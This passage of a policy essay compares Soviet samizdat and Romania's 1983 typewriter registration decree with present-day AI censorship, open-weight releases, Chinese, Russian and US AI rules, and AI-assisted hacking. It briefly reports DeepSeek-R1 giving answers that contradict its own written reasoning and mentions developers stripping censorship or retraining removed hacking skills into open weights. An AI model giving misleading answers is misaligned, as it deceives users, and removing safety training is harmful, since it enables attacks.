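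The study is good evidence that Chinese models censor political answers and weaker evidence that regulation is the cause. Pan and Xu caution that they did not establish a causal link. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and the supporting information dates the questions to June 2023, so the percentages do not describe the models of late 2026. The researchers mostly questioned the models through programming interfaces. When they tried the consumer products by hand, they also found censorship of whole conversations and accounts, so ordinary users may encounter more censorship than the percentages reflect.

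Generative AI may censor more through misleading answers than through outright refusals. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek-R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Fewer than 2 per cent produced no answer, but more than 11 per cent of the answers did not match the model's own written reasoning or the question. A Soviet reader who wanted a banned novel usually knew that it was banned, but if a model answers a question about Liu Xiaobo by describing a Japanese scientist, a user who has never heard of Liu has no reason to suspect that the answer is false.

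### The optimists' case

The best-known recent statement of the optimistic view is Cameron Berg's Wall Street Journal essay *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism* (2026). Berg, who runs a non-profit that studies AI cognition, argues that language models differ from samizdat and foreign radio because they "talk back". A model follows one person's questions wherever they lead, whereas a broadcast is the same for every listener. Berg also thinks that a model trained on human writing absorbs habits of free inquiry that no filter can remove, and that a government that insists on blind spots will get worse AI.

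Local models improve on samizdat because users can converse with them. Samizdat readers were limited to whatever texts their trusted friends happened to have. A person with a single copied model file can ask about almost any subject, follow up, and get an explanation in plain language, without knowing anyone in the opposition.

But Berg's argument depends on the conversation being private, and conversations on licensed Chinese services are not. The provider screens what users type and can suspend their accounts. Berg hopes for American models inside China, which would lack these controls, but China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. The essay's example of ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot, only partly supports the argument. ChatYuan produced a forbidden answer, calling Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression, but it was offline within 72 hours of its launch.

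The claim that models absorb free inquiry from their training is also doubtful, because governments influence the available training data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in the training data. Berg also misreads one of the Chinese rules. The 96 per cent figure in the essay is the pass mark for hand-checked training data, while a data source may contain up to 5 per cent bad content.

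Censorship has not kept Chinese models far from the frontier either. According to ChinaFile, the China scholar Xu Chenggang predicted in 2023 that censorship would stop them from approaching ChatGPT. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American models. Pan and Xu found a narrower gap on harmless questions, which Berg reads as proof that censorship damages a model. The finding fits at least as well with the opposite reading, that companies can censor politics and leave most other abilities intact.

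The optimists have a stronger case with local models. ChinaFile reports that running DeepSeek on one's own computer avoids much of the censorship, which mainly affects the official app and website, though some bias remains in the weights. Developers have also removed built-in censorship from some open models. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York organisation that supports dissidents, helps activists learn to run models locally so that no company or police force can read their questions. Running a model this way is probably the closest modern equivalent of typing samizdat at a kitchen table, and it too could matter a great deal to a small number of people. Evidence is lacking on how many activists in China or Russia do this, or what they have achieved with it.

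A local model also lacks the *Chronicle*'s network of readers who sent in news. A model running offline has no information about events after its training ended, and talking to it privately does not connect dissidents with one another.

### Why China lets companies publish weights

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models with their government's consent, whereas the Soviet government never approved of samizdat. Webster points out that Beijing could stop the companies, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the models published so far. The samizdat argument is about a state that tries to prevent copying, but China has allowed copying and instead influences what goes into the weights, which services may use them and where people can discuss the results.

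Open models have put Chinese technology into use around the world, which brings goodwill and perhaps customers for Chinese cloud companies. Publishing models also draws attention to start-ups that need money and staff. American chip controls give companies another reason to publish, Webster suggests, because a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model, and users of open weights supply their own computers. China has so far largely avoided the dictator's dilemma, since open weights have brought gains with little apparent loss of control.

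This policy could change. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger a crackdown than dissidents are.

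China's newest proposal would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the draft in October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, and told exporters to register deals involving these technologies in the meantime. Technology that is already open source is exempt. The limits would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the ministry promised automatic licences for future open-source releases, which companies could get almost as soon as they applied. This would be a light burden, but the licensing step would give the ministry a way to intervene if it changed its mind.

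Companies have their own reasons to withhold weights. In August 2026 Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model. In November it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed, promising only smaller versions of the series, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba was more likely trying to charge for a model that it considered competitive with the best American ones than responding to the export draft, which came out between the two decisions. Both models are above the draft's threshold, since *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) also gives the newer one 2.4 trillion parameters, but an open release would have qualified for an automatic licence.

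Other Chinese companies have continued to publish their model weights. By August 2026, Webster notes, Beijing had allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's open release and Alibaba's closed one a few months later suggest that Beijing was leaving the choice to the companies.

If Beijing ordered companies to stop publishing open models, it could not recall the ones already published. Copies are on computers all over the world, so the samizdat argument is right on this point. But those models would become outdated, and a state that controls the developers can decide whether anything newer replaces them. Soviet censors had no such power over writers, who could produce a new text with a pencil.

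### Russia's rules

Russia has less influence over what goes into open models, because its companies do not publish the leading ones. Its legislators have concentrated on the state's own use of AI. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that the State Duma, the lower house, passed a law on 8 July that creates two categories of approved model. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops, fully controls and hosts in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may include foreign open-source components. Both must conform to the country's "traditional moral and spiritual values", and the government may require state bodies and sensitive industries to use only approved models. These provisions are due to take effect on 1 March 2027, and existing systems that keep their data in Russia have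 until September 2032 to comply.

In June 2026 the Russian government dropped the idea of going further by banning foreign models, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). After the vote, the Duma stressed that the law does not prohibit foreign platforms, as Moscow 24's *В Госдуме заявили, что закон об ИИ не запрещает использование зарубежных платформ* (2026) reports.

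Allowing foreign components is practical for a country that trails in AI, but those components carry their developers' choices about content. Pan and Xu warn that companies building on Chinese models may unintentionally pass on Chinese censorship, and a Russian developer could easily do so. The new law changes little for a private citizen with a capable computer, who faces more danger from older Russian laws on what people may publish. Those laws apply whether or not a model helped write the text.

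## The comparison between typewriter licences and AI licences

One argument against licensing AI in a democracy uses the example of Romania, where in 1983 the police gained the power to decide who could own a typewriter. In the Soviet Union, the KGB used type samples from typewriters mainly to trace texts that had already appeared. The Romanian decree helped the police trace texts too, but it also kept typewriters from people they distrusted, whatever those people meant to write.

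### Romania's typewriter decree

Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania issued Decree 98 in the spring of 1983. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported at the time that it took effect on 28 April and required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police. The decree's stated purpose was to stop people typing anti-Communist leaflets. CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950) describes an earlier Romanian order to register typewriters and duplicating machines with the militia, the communist-era police. The agency marked the one-page report as unevaluated.

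Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, lists the 1983 terms in *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* but gives no source for them, so they need checking against documents of the time. The best of these is *Rules for Registration of Typewriters, Copiers* (1983), the Interior Ministry's instructions for carrying out the decree, printed that May in Romania's official gazette, Buletinul Oficial. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine fiercely hostile to Ceaușescu, describes how the police treated private owners and quotes an American newspaper report from mid-April.

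| Term listed in the newsletter | Evidence from 1983 |
|---|---|
| Owners apply in writing to the police to keep or buy a typewriter | Ministry rules let shops sell to individuals only with written police clearance; the magazine describes permits for existing owners |
| Owners give the police a type sample | The ministry required yearly samples from offices; the magazine reports that police "fingerprinted" private machines |
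| Police turn down anyone with a criminal record, and anyone they consider "a danger to public order or state security" | The American newspaper reported the second ground; support for the first is lacking |
| An owner who loses the licence has 10 days to sell the machine to a state shop, and may appeal once | None; the magazine reports confiscation without payment |
| Owners report a loss or theft within 24 hours, and may not rent the machine out or use it away from home | The ministry set offices the same 24-hour deadline |
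| Offenders pay $240 and lose the machine | The magazine supports confiscation but does not mention the fine |

It is well supported that owners needed police permission and that the police could refuse it on political grounds. The newsletter is the only source for the forced sale, the single appeal and the size of the fine. The sources may not actually conflict over payment, since the police could have made some owners sell their machines and confiscated machines from others.

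The ministry's rules mostly concern workplaces, and they are more thorough than anything in the Lithuanian files. At the start of each year an office had to type out the whole keyboard of every machine in lower and upper case, then type each character again with an "h" after it. The "h" was probably meant to help an examiner see whether a character sat too high or leaned to one side. Offices kept these samples for five years, normally with the person in charge of secret documents. Repair shops needed police authorisation, could accept only registered machines and had to record which letters they repaired, so an owner could not easily disguise a typewriter by changing its type. When an office scrapped a machine, the militia took the arms that carried the letters.

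Private owners also had to take their typewriters to a police station every year so that officers could inspect the keys, according to a 1986 magazine report reprinted by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. According to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014), owners had to explain why they needed a typewriter, and shops did not sell them. If so, the clearance for buyers may have had little effect.

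The harshest story comes from The Eighth Hungarian Tribe. Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow in Cluj, reported an old typewriter her husband had left in the attic. It was too heavy for her to carry to the station, so she told the officer to send someone for it and keep it. A week later the police took the typewriter and arrested her, and she received three months in jail. The story is hard to rely on without a second source, and a jail term exceeds the penalties in the newsletter's list.

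It is also hard to say how much the decree achieved, because typewriter registration was one part of a wider repression and its separate effect is impossible to measure. According to Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016), samizdat was weaker in Romania than elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, mainly because the country's political police were unusually repressive. Borbely Erno, who founded an underground Hungarian group, recalled that he kept its core to three people and knew they could easily get caught, because the secret police listened in everywhere and had many informers. The group got many of its texts from Hungary, Austria and France, and hoped to send its own to Western radio stations that broadcast back into Romania, much as the *Chronicle* had reached Soviet listeners.

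### The argument against licensing AI

Pessimists Archive lists the terms and suggests that people debating large language models would be wise to remember them, but it leaves most of the argument to the reader. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, shared the comparison in November 2023. Meta had a stake in the debate because it published open-weight models and would have had to comply with many of the licensing schemes under discussion, though this does not affect whether the comparison is sound.

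The comparison is strongest as a point about prior restraint. A language model, like a typewriter, can produce a love letter, a tax return or a political leaflet. An official who decides whether someone may have one is ruling on everything that person might write with it, whereas Glavlit's censors ruled on manuscripts they could read.

A licence also gives officials discretion over speech. The Romanian police could apply the phrase "a danger to public order or state security" to almost anyone they disliked. An American law would use more careful words, but somebody would still have to interpret a test such as "unacceptable risk", and an official who objected to a model's political answers could delay its licence on safety grounds. Even if no official did this, a company that wanted its licence quickly would have a reason to make the model's answers more agreeable before applying.

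The cost of getting an AI licence tends to favour large companies. If it were a hypothetical $5 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of its revenue on the licence, and one with $10 million would spend half. A group that gives its weights away would have the most trouble, because it has no sales to recover the money from.

Pool's guideline of enforcing the law after publication would avoid all this. Anyone could release a model, and the courts would deal with any fraud, libel or computer break-ins afterwards, as they do when no AI is involved. This seems right for text that people write with a model. A libel is no worse for being drafted with a model, and the courts can hold the person who publishes it responsible. The guideline is harder to apply to the release of the model itself, since other people may use the weights for things that have little to do with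 publishing.

### Developers and users

The newsletter post also appears on HumanProgress, a Cato Institute website, where it ends with the claim that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union are considering licences "to use" large language models. That wording overstates the parallel with Romania. A rule requiring every user to have a licence would resemble the typewriter decree, but the usual proposals put the main duty on the companies that train the models.

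A good example is the registry that *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed four months before LeCun shared the comparison. Developers of models near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 would have to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights. Registration would not necessarily bring any other requirements, and nobody would have to explain to the police why they wanted to use a model.

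But the proposal would also make it unlawful for individuals, companies and governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. One penalty for deceptive or inadequate disclosure is removal from the registry, which would make the model illegal for everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. Such a registry is much milder than the Romanian decree, but it could be used to ban models, which the word "registration" does not suggest.

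Opponents can also point out that registration may lead to fuller licensing. Hadfield and colleagues call it a foundation for such licensing where policymakers see a need, and compare this with the licences that lawyers, insurers and hospitals must already hold. They are treating AI as an industry, while people who compare it with typewriters are treating it as a means of expression. Neither description covers everything a general-purpose model does, so choosing one decides much of the argument in advance.

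In 2023, a threshold near GPT-4's capability would have exempted almost every small developer. Models have improved so much since then that the same threshold would probably now cover some that fit on a gaming computer. Unless someone kept raising the threshold, a registry meant for a few companies could slowly become a registry of ordinary tools. The proposal also includes a size test, which would slow this down.

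### Misuse and enforcement after the fact

A typed leaflet can do harm only through the people who read it. Model weights contain capabilities as well as ideas, and a model connected to the right software can look for flaws in a computer system and attack it without persuading anyone. This is the main reason to doubt that a rule for typewriters should apply to AI.

There is now some evidence of such misuse. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Open models were therefore part of the problem, but licensing them would not have cut off the resold access.

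In the same report, the agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If so, governments could reduce much of the harm by getting organisations to secure their systems, without restricting anyone's access to a model. This is a serious objection to licensing, although many organisations do not follow good practice, and cheap, persistent attacks are more likely to reach them. The agency's findings justify concern about open models but only weakly support a rule as intrusive as a licence.

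Enforcement after the fact also works less well against anonymous attackers than against newspapers. In a simple model, a penalty deters someone only if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from the offence

A newspaper prints its name and address, so the chance of catching an offender is close to 1 and a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it. If an attacker expects to gain $10,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be worth more than $1 million to that person. Few attackers could pay it, and many live in countries that will not extradite them. The developer of an open model is much easier to find, so a law could hold developers liable for harm they should have prevented. That would respect Pool's preference for acting afterwards, though the fear of large claims might keep a small developer from publishing weights.

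### The American proposals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models), but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require before a model's release.

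Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If releasing a model is a kind of publishing, this is prior restraint. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but a power to block models without such standards could leave officials with more discretion, depending on how Congress worded it. The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is the part of the draft that fits best with Pool's approach.

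Requiring approval before release would probably restrict open-weight models the most. A company can change or switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. A regulator therefore has good reason to be stricter with an open model before its release, which is what opponents of prior restraint fear.

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees separately recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They said American companies were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called this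 adoption a security risk that would take years to undo.

| | Romanian decree | Frontier AI proposals | House chairmen's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under control | Anyone who owns or wants a typewriter | Developers of the most capable models | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure |
| What the state restricts | Owning, buying and using the machine | Models that the government judges dangerous; under the MONITOR Act, any advanced model until approval | Chinese models in that work |
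| Ground for refusal | The owner's record or supposed danger to the state | The danger of the model | The model's country of origin |
| Appeal | One, according to Pessimists Archive | Normally the federal courts, unless Congress limits their review | Depends on the law or rule that adopts the proposal |

The biggest difference is that the Romanian police judged the typewriter's owner, whereas the proposals to license frontier AI would have regulators judge the model. This makes a political blacklist of users much less likely. American courts can also overturn an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary, while a Romanian owner could at best appeal within a one-party state.

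The House chairmen's proposal would leave private citizens free to download Chinese models. In federal contracting, the government would be setting conditions for its own suppliers, as buyers normally do. The rule for sensitive infrastructure goes further, because private companies run much of it. Both rules would exclude a model because of where it came from, even if tests found nothing wrong with it.

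Developers can also make a model less dangerous without requiring permission to use it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The weights still became public on 4 November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

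The reduction was modest. The model's score on the test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a far more capable hacking tool than its predecessor. Filtering also hinders legitimate users, since people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. And anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to train the missing skills back in, much as developers have removed political censorship from other open models.
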